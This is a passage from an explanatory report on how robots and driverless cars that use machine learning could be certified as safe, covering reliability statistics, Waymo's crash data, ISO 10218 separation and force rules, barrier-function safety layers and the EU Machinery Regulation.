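Fresz, Brajovic and Huber (2025) reached a similar conclusion from earlier studies of how practitioners view certification. They expect certification to rely mainly on analysing how the system was developed. Explanation methods and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check a model's behaviour, can help but do not fully solve the problem.

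### Why regulators approve medical models

Regulators have approved machine learning in medicine, so these obstacles do not rule out every dangerous use. In 2021, Winter and colleagues noted that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still working towards a framework for such medical software. By the summer of 2025, the FDA's public list of authorised medical devices that use AI had more than 1,200 entries, most of them in radiology. Some of these devices flag scans with signs of a stroke or a bleed in the brain so that a doctor looks at those first. Missing a stroke would belong at CL 3 on TÜV Austria's scale because the patient could die.

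Most of these models can be trained and tested on known answers, because experts can label the scans and later examinations can show whether a reading was correct. Makers have also mostly submitted models that don't change after testing, so hospitals use the version that was tested, although the FDA now lets makers get its agreement to some kinds of update in advance. One patient's scan does not depend on what the model concluded about the last patient, so errors do not compound as they can in a robot.

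Domain shift remains a problem after a model is frozen, because the hospital may buy a new scanner or treat different patients. This is one reason the clinician matters. Suppose the software misses 10% of bleeds and a radiologist misses 5%. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only 0.5%. The real figure will be higher, because some scans are hard for both and a radiologist who trusts the software may look less carefully, but the radiologist can still catch many of the software's mistakes. At the gearbox bench, nobody has time to catch the robot's mistakes, because an arm moving at one metre per second travels 25 cm in the quarter of a second that a person typically needs to react.

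A few medical systems work without a specialist checking each result. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides whether to refer the patient. In the supporting trial, it detected the disease in about 87% of the patients who had it. That can be good enough for screening, because many people with diabetes would otherwise miss their eye examination, the disease usually develops slowly, and patients with a negative result are tested again in a year. A detector that missed 13% of the workers who came too close to a robot would be useless as a safety function.

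Like medical models, the person detector can be tested because people can label its images and developers can freeze its weights. But a clinician can catch a medical model's mistakes or correct them at a later appointment. The detector has no such backup, so its own miss rate must be low enough to keep the worker safe.

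## How much testing would a high-risk use need?

The person detector at the gearbox bench would be hard to certify because it would need so many tests. A perfect score on 20 images proves very little, because even a detector that misses one worker in ten would get one about 12% of the time.

### From images to hours

Let p be the probability of a miss in each trial, and suppose the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who accepts the usual 5% risk needs enough trials to bring this probability down to 0.05:

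(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Conversely, n trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

To show 99% accuracy, the detector has to get all 299 of 299 images right. If it misses one, the tester needs 473 images in total, and if it misses two, 628. Showing 99.9% accuracy takes 2,995 images without a miss, and each further nine multiplies the number by about ten.

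The same rule works for hours of operation:

| Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit of | Faultless hours needed | One robot, day and night | A thousand robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2, PL d | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3, PL e | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |

The arm at the bench needs at least PL d, so a thousand identical arms would have to run for 125 days without a dangerous failure. If the developer retrains the network during that time, the test has to start again.

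Testing hours only count if the detector had something to detect. If a worker approaches the arm ten times an hour, 3 million hours contain 30 million approaches. The developer could save time by having people walk up to the arm every few seconds, but 30 million approaches by the same twenty testers would amount to far fewer than 30 million independent trials.

### Why ordinary software is spared this test

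No machinery standard requires a manufacturer to run an ordinary safety program for 3 million hours. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, and strongly recommends it at SIL 4, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, objected that the aviation software standard DO-178B required a very low probability of failure but, because nobody could demonstrate it, accepted other evidence that they considered insufficient. They were also astonished that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what can be inferred about a system's reliability from following the practices for a given SIL. A learned function that cannot pass the 3-million-hour test is therefore in the same position as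 most of the software already in service.

The comparison still matters because the two start from different evidence. Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development makes it more probable that a program has no faults, which is different from claiming that it has a particular failure rate. A few lines of code that compare a measured distance with 80 cm may well have no faults, in which case they will never fail. A network that misses 12 people in 10,000 test images certainly fails sometimes, and only data can show how often. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) add in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance, so more of it has to come from testing in operation.

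### The classic results

Engineers faced these numbers long before they used neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. The paper calls failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability". PL e falls within that range, and PL d lies just above it.

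They also examined the shortcut of fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as the testers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to make the program reliable enough for the aircraft, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli found one way to shorten the testing, which works for systems that receive few inputs in service but can process each one quickly in the laboratory. If a system gets one input a day and testing it takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing fall to 1.3 years. The person detector could benefit if the tester counts approaches instead of video frames. A computer could replay 30 million recorded approaches fairly quickly, but somebody would first have to record them and label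 the people in them.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an observer should expect after watching a system run for t₀ hours without failure. If the observer has no other knowledge, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only a one-in-ten chance of lasting another 9,000. To give it even odds of lasting another million hours, an observer must first watch it run for a million hours without failing, or have strong evidence from other sources.

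A developer's good record provides only some of that evidence. If all n of a company's earlier projects met their target, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will too. After ten successes in a row, the eleventh project still has about an 8% chance of missing its target, even if it is similar to the others.

The best-known calculation is in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Kalra and Paddock (2016) worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as American drivers, who had 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013.

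| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if the test has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% better than human drivers' (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million |

A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that, before release, developers could not show by test driving alone that their cars were safe enough.

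The limit on what testing can show depends on the system, what else is known about it and the money available. People often cite this literature as if it had set a fixed limit, but Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading of their own paper.

### Starting with some confidence

The rule of three doesn't use what the developer knew before the test. Bayesian statistics can use that knowledge, but the developer has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. When the data contain few or no failures, details of those probabilities that the developer made up can determine the result.

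Zhao and colleagues use a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90% sure that the car is already a hundred times safer than a human driver. The method then assumes the worst about everything the assessor left open. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the rate the developers were aiming for and p the rate they want to rule out, then after n miles without a death the confidence that the true rate is below p is at least

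θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With 90% prior confidence, the car needs to drive 69 million miles without a death to show that it matches human drivers, instead of 275 million. With 10% prior confidence, it needs 476 million, so the method can also lengthen the test.

The same formula applies to the arm. Suppose the developers aimed for 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour and want to show that the rate is below 10⁻⁶. If they are 90% sure they reached their aim, they need about 750,000 failure-free hours, or about a month with a thousand robots running nonstop. If they are only 10% sure, they need 5.2 million hours.

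The result then depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest a relatively simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. A developer whose network itself performs the safety function has no such subsystem to rely on. The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that each mile is independent of the others. No amount of faultless driving can support a claim that the failure rate is below ε.

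Developers can also deploy in stages, starting with a few machines to limit the harm from an undetected fault and adding more as faultless hours accumulate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work on calculating how much exposure the evidence justifies at each stage. Staged deployment makes the testing feasible, but the first people to work beside the machines face a risk that nobody has yet measured.

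### Testing in simulation

Testing in simulation is much cheaper. By 2020, according to Zhao and colleagues, the driverless taxi company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. If simulated miles were as good as real ones, Waymo would have covered the 275 million miles many times over.

Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast computers have made very long tests feasible. The remaining doubt is whether the simulator presents the right situations and whether the program that marks the results can distinguish failures from successes. For the detector, the simulator would have to draw workers so realistically that the network makes the same mistakes on them as on real workers.

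Rare-event sampling makes simulation more efficient by concentrating on dangerous situations. Suppose that in one approach out of 100,000 the worker is crouching behind a trolley, and that the detector misses 1% of these workers and nobody else. Its overall miss rate is then one in 10 million. A test with ordinary approaches would need about 10 million of them to find one miss. Instead, the tester simulates 10,000 crouching workers, finds about 100 misses, and multiplies the resulting 1% by the frequency of such approaches:

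0.01 × 0.00001 = 10⁻⁷

Statisticians call the general method importance sampling. It draws each situation x from a distribution q(x) that favours situations where the detector is likely to fail, and weights the result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is how often x really occurs. This greatly reduces the number of simulations needed, but the estimate is accurate only if the values used for p(x) are. If workers crouch behind the trolley ten times as often as assumed, the true miss rate is ten times the estimate, and the error can't be detected from the 10,000 simulations. A situation that the simulator never generates, such as a worker under a reflective blanket, adds nothing to the estimate even if the detector misses it every time.

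A simulation can also be biased by the cases it starts from. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver at a time with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about crashes caused by human mistakes such as speeding. But the reconstructions include no crashes of a kind that only software would cause, because people were driving in the original cases.

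### Waymo's 271 million miles

Driverless cars are the largest real-world test of a safety-critical system that depends on machine learning. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They were in about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 human drivers would have had.

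Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that US regulators require from operators of driverless cars, whoever was at fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same counties, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. People do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so the company raises the human rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction would be smaller, but still about 74%.

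The data are too coarse to adjust for time of day, and they cover almost no snow. The human drivers also include drunk and exhausted ones, so the figures show that Waymo is safer than human drivers on average, but not necessarily safer than a sober, attentive one.

Independent researchers reached a similar result with less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. After removing duplicate reports and scrapes too minor for a person to report, the researchers found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. They could not make the same comparison for Waymo's competitors, which do not publish their mileage.

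Road testing has worked for injuries. Waymo has passed the 161 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for detecting a 20% improvement, and its improvement is much larger. Deaths are harder to assess because Waymo still considers its mileage too small for a separate comparison of fatal crashes. Its total is very close to 275 million miles, but that figure applies only to a test without any deaths. Waymo also collected these miles while carrying passengers, so most of the evidence came after the decision to let the cars drive alone.

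Events in November 2026 showed the limits of this record. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the department said cars had kept entering construction zones despite an earlier restriction and the corrections Waymo made after similar incidents in May. The department called this "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too. Technopolis News reported that California's ban will stay in place until the company shows it has taken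 effective corrective action.

None of this contradicts the 82%, because that comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo had driven too few freeway miles to include them. The failed correction illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 warning that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the system for a long time afterwards.

### A new version or a new city

Waymo's figures combine every version of its software since the service began. Waymo explains that separating the versions would leave too few miles for each, and that it approves new releases by other means, including simulation and a structured safety argument. Strictly speaking, 271 million miles driven by older versions prove nothing about a new one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests that support a reliability claim to use the same version of the software that the claim covers.

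In practice the old miles are worth something, and Zhao and colleagues calculated how much. Suppose a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim in their earlier example, and the developer then updates it. The further miles needed depend on how sure the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
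|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the belief that it is at least as good as the old version is weaker than the strong belief that the old version met its design goal.

The same calculation applies to a new city. A company entering one with snow and trams would have little basis for saying it was 99% sure, because results vary even among the cities where Waymo already operates. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, and IIHS found that its crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers', although the sample was small.

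A large fleet can at least check quickly for serious deterioration. Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week earlier in 2026. Human drivers in its areas have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo could show that a new version is no worse than those drivers after about 14 million miles without a serious crash, which would take three and a half weeks. Showing that the new version matches Waymo's own record of about 0.01 per million would take around 300 million such miles, or almost a year and a half at the same pace, and the software could not be changed during that time.

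### Could a factory robot gather such a record?

At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271 million miles took about 11 million hours to drive. That is more than three times the 3 million faultless hours needed for PL d, so a successful robot maker could accumulate enough running time. A fleet of 1,250 robot arms running continuously would reach 11 million hours in about a year.

Waymo's cars, however, were involved in about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ injury crashes per hour, a rate that would miss even SIL 1 if every crash counted as a dangerous failure. This exaggerates the problem, because many of the crashes were other people's fault, but it shows how different the two standards are. A driverless car replaces a human driver who crashes fairly often, so it can be a great improvement and still hurt people. The arm adds a new hazard at the bench, which the factory could avoid with a fence.

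Factories also differ from one another more than the streets of one city do. One plant may have skylights, and another may put its workers in hooded overalls. Testing on a thousand robot arms can be added together only if the arms run the same model under conditions that belong to the same application domain. If the maker adjusts the network for each plant, the testing of each version has to be counted separately.

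Testers also have to notice the failures. A car crash leaves damage and a report, but if the detector misses a worker who steps away before the arm reaches them, no one is hurt and the log looks normal. One solution is to run the network alongside a conventional laser scanner, which stops the arm, and compare the two. Workers stay protected during the test, and a person can examine every disagreement.

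The log must also record whether each error was a false alarm or a missed danger, because a false alarm at the bench stops production for twelve seconds, while a worker may lose a hand if the software misses a real danger. Salako and Muhammad found that records that count failures without making this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

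Another option is to set a target that a fleet can test. In September 2026, China's standards authority approved the start of work on an international standard for AI safety in cars. Chinese and American experts will lead the work together. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) quotes Li Bo of the Chinese automotive standards institute, who gave the limit for automated driving as one failure per 10,000 operating hours. Developers would divide this allowance among the AI subsystems.

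By the rule of three, showing a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours without a failure, which a thousand cars can drive in 30 hours. If ten subsystems shared the allowance equally, each would need 300,000 hours, which would take the same fleet less than two weeks. Li did not define a failure, and many failures of a driving system would hurt nobody. Numerically, though, the limit is a hundred times the upper limit of PL d. It is also close to the rate at which human drivers in Waymo's cities have injury crashes, about one in 10,600 hours if they average 25 miles per hour. Applied to the detector at the bench, the limit would allow it to miss a worker about once every fourteen months of continuous running.

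## How are robots approved to work beside people today?

Robots already work within reach of people in factories under certificates for conventional sensors, brakes and safety controllers. These parts do not rely on machine learning, so factories do not have to wait for a learned detector that can pass such tests.

The main standard is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 applies to robot makers, and Part 2 applies to integrators, the companies that combine a robot with its gripper, sensors and workpieces. A US version followed in September 2025, according to Wiley Industry News' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard* (2025).

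### What counts as collaborative

Manufacturers have long sold light, rounded arms as "collaborative robots", but the 2025 edition of the standard no longer uses the term. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of Part 2, explains that only an application can be collaborative. The application includes the workpieces and the task program, so an arm that is acceptable for handling boxes of paper tissues may not be acceptable for handling hot metal bolts. The standard applies only to workplaces where the people nearby are working adults and the public has little or no access.

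Part 1 divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot weighs at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 N and moves no faster than 25 cm per second, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). Its safety functions need only PL b or SIL 1. A robot that exceeds any of these limits is Class II and needs PL d or SIL 2, the level that the risk assessment gave for the arm at the gearbox bench.

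Part 2 describes three ways to let a person share the robot's space while it moves. In hand guiding, the worker leads the arm by a handle, usually with a switch that stops the arm when released. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance to the nearest person, and the arm slows or stops early enough to avoid contact. In power and force limiting, the arm may touch the worker, but not hard enough to injure them.

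For the last method, the standard lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguishes an impact, after which the body part can recoil, from clamping, where it cannot. Integrators have to measure the forces in the finished application. They can estimate a permissible speed beforehand by treating the body part as a spring. With the quantities that *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) defines, the limit is

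v_max = F_max / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_r + 1/m_h

F_max is the largest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body region, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body region. If the force limit is 280 N, the stiffness is 25,000 N/m, and the masses are 10 kg and 40 kg, then μ is 8 kg and the arm may move at up to about 0.63 m/s. This speed limit applies whenever contact is possible, so Hartmann and colleagues expect that faster applications will often do better with separation monitoring, which lets the arm run at full speed while nobody is near.

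### How far away must the worker be?

The required distance has to cover everything that can happen between the moment a person comes too close and the moment the arm stands still. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) writes it as a sum, which in full is

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first term is how far the person walks, at speed v_h, while the system reacts (T_r) and the arm stops (T_s). The second is how far the arm travels at speed v_r before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a hand that reaches into the sensing field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The formula comes from an earlier technical specification and became a binding part of the standard in 2025.

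If nobody measures the person's speed, the calculation uses 1.6 m/s, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021). Suppose the arm at the bench moves at 1 m/s and takes 0.3 seconds to stop, and the three allowances add up to 0.2 m. The second column of figures shows the results for a slow detector, which takes 0.3 seconds to react instead of 0.1.

| | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.3 s |
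|---|---|---|
| The worker walks | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| The arm moves before braking | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| The arm moves while braking | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| **Required distance** | **1.09 m** | **1.61 m** |

Each extra tenth of a second adds 26 cm. If the arm can reach 0.9 m in every direction, the floor area people must avoid while it runs at this speed grows from 12 to 20 square metres.

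The required distance also depends on how fast the engineer assumes people move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* calculates only 0.35 m, partly by assuming 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. At the usual 1.6 m/s, the same set-up would need 0.53 m. A reaching hand can move faster than that, and *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) cites a related standard for light curtains that assumes 2 m/s for hands and arms. That speed would raise the 1.09 m at the bench to 1.25 m.

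The controller can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest speed at which the arm can still stop in time. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses an arm that brakes at 2.5 m/s², a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and an allowance of 0.25 m. With those values, the arm may move at 1.4 m/s towards a person 2 m away and at 0.56 m/s towards a person 1 m away. It has to stand still once the distance falls to 0.49 m.

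### A learned planner with a certified veto

These rules don't depend on how the arm decides where to go, so a factory can use them to supervise a learned planner. In this design, called runtime assurance, a simple, trusted component overrides a complex, untrusted controller before the system reaches a dangerous state.

At the bench, the planner might generate a new movement every few milliseconds. The safety layer uses a certified sensor to measure how far away the worker is, then calculates whether the arm could still stop in time if it made that movement. The layer allows the movement if the arm could stop, and otherwise slows or brakes the arm. It has to intervene while there is still time to brake, so it checks where the movement would lead as well as where the arm is now.

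An auditor then has to examine the sensor, the safety layer, the brakes and the connections between them, and confirm that the planner cannot bypass the safety layer or change its settings. The developer can retrain the planner every week without changing the certified parts, so long as the new version does not put the arm to uses that the risk assessment did not cover.

Simple braking wastes time if a small detour would have been enough. Some designs therefore look for the permitted command closest to the one the planner proposed. A common way to define "permitted" is a control barrier function, h(x), which is zero or positive when the state x is safe and negative when it is not. The state includes the positions and speeds of the arm and the worker. The controller may issue a command u only if

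∇h(x) · [f(x) + g(x)u] ≥ −α(h(x))

Here f(x) describes how the state changes by itself and g(x) describes the effect of the command, so the left side is the rate at which h changes. The term α(h) is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The condition therefore lets the arm's safety margin shrink quickly while it is large, but only slowly as it nears zero.

Suppose h is the distance to the worker minus 0.5 m, and α(h) is 2h. When the worker is 1.5 m away, h is 1 and the gap may close at up to 2 m/s. At 0.75 m it may close at 0.5 m/s, and at 0.5 m it may not close at all. If the system starts in a safe state and every command meets the condition, h never becomes negative.

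This mathematical proof assumes that the equations describe the real arm and the real worker, the sensors measure the state correctly, and the computer checks often enough. It also assumes that every safe state has a permitted command, which the example does not ensure. If a worker 0.6 m away walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the gap must not close faster than 0.2 m/s, so the arm would have to retreat at at least 1.4 m/s. It may not be able to reverse that quickly, or it may have a wall behind it.

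Parma and colleagues define h as the smallest distance predicted between the arm and the person if the arm braked now, minus the 0.25 m allowance. The prediction assumes that the person's acceleration stays constant while the arm brakes. In a simulation of just over four hours, an arm with this controller completed 789 laps of a pick-and-place task, compared with 41 for an arm with a conventional separation monitor. The arm with the new controller sometimes swerved, so it reached 93% of the points on its route, while the conventional version reached them all.

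The safety guarantee failed in the paper's recordings from a real arm, although the paper concludes that the method "mathematically guarantees safety". When a person moved quickly towards the robot, h became negative while the arm was still moving towards them, because the arm could not reverse at once. The theorem is sound, but no permitted command existed at that moment. Parma and colleagues suggest a larger allowance, which would reduce the gain in output.

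The controller also failed to find a command in time in 0.0004% of its cycles, or about seven times an hour at 500 cycles a second. Each time, it repeated the previous command, which was only two thousandths of a second old, so most of these lapses would not be dangerous. A certifier would still want to know how many can occur in a row, because PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours.

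The experiment did not include a learned planner, although Parma and colleagues cite other work that uses barrier functions to correct movements learned by reinforcement learning. A camera tracked 18 points on the person's body. Developers nearly always use neural networks for this kind of tracking, so a safety function designed to exclude machine learning can still depend on it through the sensor.

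### What certifiers have approved

Three products of 2026 show how far certified equipment has come.

| Product | Certifier | What it certified | Anything learned in the safety function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonair ADAR One, an ultrasonic sensor | exida | The sensor, to SIL 2 and PL d | The maker calls the safety channel deterministic and advises keeping it apart from AI |
| Sensory Robotics SR-1, an add-on for existing arms | UL | The safety system, under UL 1740 and to PL d | Not stated |
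| Mantis Robotics MR-1, a robot arm | SGS Fimko | The arm with its built-in safety functions, under ISO 10218-1 and to PL d | Not stated |

The ADAR One sends out sound and measures the echoes. It covers half a sphere, whereas an ordinary safety laser scanner covers a single plane. In Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor*, Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, explains that sound travels at a known speed and that an echo either returns within a defined time or does not. This lets the company state a worst-case response time, the T_r that an integrator needs for the separation formula. A thick coat returns a weaker echo than a steel cabinet, but engineers can measure such differences and set limits for them.

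The SR-1 uses 3D vision to create safety zones around large industrial arms. Robotics and Automation News reports that certification took 20 months and that the system's dangerous failure rate is 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, almost six times lower than the PL d limit. Like any such figure, this rate does not include how often the system would miss a person while all its parts were working. The maker advertises the SR-1 for robots of any payload, reach or speed, but a heavy, fast arm still takes longer to stop and needs more distance.

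The MR-1 can move at up to 10 m/s without a fence. At that speed, it would travel a metre in a reaction time of a tenth of a second, more than its reach of 0.9 m. It can therefore move at full speed only while people are well away. Werner reports in *Safety Certification for Fenceless, High-Speed Industrial Robot* that the robot slows down automatically when its range sensors detect something moving. Mantis counts 47 safety functions, all at PL d, compared with 17 in commonly used robots. The certificate covers the arm alone, so an integrator still has to assess each application under Part 2.

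Measuring the distance to an object does not require machine learning, and neither does 3D vision that only checks whether something occupies a zone. Mantis markets its technology as "Physical AI", but that label does not show that SGS Fimko certified a learned safety function. Unless the two companies disclose how their detection works, neither product is a useful precedent for certifying a neural network that detects people.

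### Where a simple veto is not enough

If the sensor misses the worker, the safety layer will allow the robot to move into them. A laser scanner that sweeps the floor at leg height will not detect an arm that reaches in above the beam. Sandven argues for 3D sensing for this reason, and for combining different kinds of sensor instead of using several of the same kind. Conventional sensors have an easier task than a neural network because they do not have to recognise a person. They can respond to any object above a certain size, and an engineer can test this with a rod or a cylinder. This means the arm also stops for objects that are not people, such as a trolley.

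The approach also assumes that stopping is safe. For an arm bolted to the floor it usually is, but an arm that stops while pressing a hand against the bench keeps the hand trapped. Part 2 therefore has rules on preventing people from being trapped and on moving the arm without drive power. Part 1 requires the arm to hold a safe position if the power fails. Other robots need a different solution, especially two-legged ones, which may fall over when they stop. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that automation teams should define approved exit states in advance for when a robot loses its authorisation to act.

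A robot that simply stands still does not need to understand what has happened, but one with more elaborate responses has to judge which one fits, and it can judge wrongly. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its software misjudged the situation and made the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

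Factories complain more often about lost production. In the simulation by Parma and colleagues, the conventional monitor slowed the arm to an average of 15% of its planned speed. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* reports that most safety improvements have made shared work less efficient, which makes companies less willing to adopt it. Sensory Robotics says that restarting after a conventional stop can take up to ten minutes. If the worker at the bench approached ten times an hour, ten-minute restarts would leave the arm no time to work. Hartmann and colleagues add that the new measurements and paperwork will probably raise engineering costs even for simple applications.

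Much of this loss comes from cautious settings, which integrators can improve without weakening the safety function. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) proposes recording where people walk and stand, then adjusting the layout of the scanner's zones to match. The camera is used only for recording, while the scanner still protects people and the separation formula still sets the distance. Faster sensors and brakes also help, since cutting the reaction time by a tenth of a second shortens that distance by the same 26 cm that a slower detector would add.

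A safety layer that checks only distance and speed responds the same way whether the robot is holding a blade or a sponge. An arm limited to 100 N of force exerts a pressure of 100 N/cm² if the contact area is 1 cm², but 10,000 N/cm² if a blade's edge reduces that area to 0.01 cm². Separation monitoring can keep the blade away from people if the engineer counts its full length as part of the robot. It would not protect them from a gearbox housing that slips from the gripper at speed, because the housing keeps moving after the arm stops.

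Under ISO 10218, the integrator has to deal with such hazards before the robot starts work. Part 2 treats the gripper, the workpieces and the task program as parts of the application, and has a separate annex on grippers and other tools. If the arm only handles gearbox parts, the integrator can round off sharp edges, choose a gripper that holds its load when the power fails, and measure the pressure of each possible contact. The safety layer then does not need to recognise objects such as blades, because the arm can never pick them up.

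This works as long as someone can list the tasks in advance. A learned planner that accepts spoken requests might have the robot fetch a knife for a worker, an application the integrator would not have assessed. The integrator could restrict the planner to approved tools and tasks, or fence off everything else, but the factory would lose much of the flexibility it bought the planner for.

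## What do laws and standards allow a learned safety function to do?

Neither the EU nor the United States bans the use of a neural network as a safety function. From January 2027, EU law will require a notified body to examine some learned safety functions, but inspection companies disagree about whether this includes a network whose weights no longer change. US law requires no such examination. Neither EU nor US law specifies how often a network may fail to detect a person.

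### The EU's list of riskier machines

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Makers will still assess most machines themselves, but Annex I lists exceptions in two parts. A notified body must always be involved for products in Part A, and for products in Part B unless the maker fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

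A summary by the European Parliament lists six categories in Part A. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two involve machine learning:

- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions
- machinery with such systems built in, if nobody has sold those systems separately.

Under the current consolidated text of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026), a product belongs in Part A if it presents a serious potential risk and meets at least one further condition, such as a lack of harmonised standards or uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology. Both of these conditions apply to learned safety functions today. The European Commission can move a category to Part B if this changes.

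When a machine has a built-in learned system, the notified body examines only that system. If the maker of the gearbox arm buys a person detector that a notified body has already assessed, the arm doesn't need another assessment just because it contains the detector. A learned planner behind a conventional safety layer is in neither category, because the planner does not ensure a safety function.

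A robot arm whose behaviour is entirely learned is harder to classify. If its maker relies on training to keep the arm away from people, the learned behaviour is the protective measure and belongs in Part A. If the maker claims that the learned behaviour serves no safety function, the arm could fall outside Part A, but the maker would need another way to reduce the risk.

### Does a frozen model count?

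Developers normally train a person detector, freeze its weights and ship the same version to every customer. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the term covers such a detector.

TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (2026) concludes that a model frozen after training does not fall into this category. TÜV AI.Lab, a joint venture of five German inspection companies, adds that frozen models are especially common in practice. The inspection company Intertek (2025) disagrees, arguing that a network's behaviour evolved during training, so the network counts even if it can no longer learn. On this reading, the category also includes a controller trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen.

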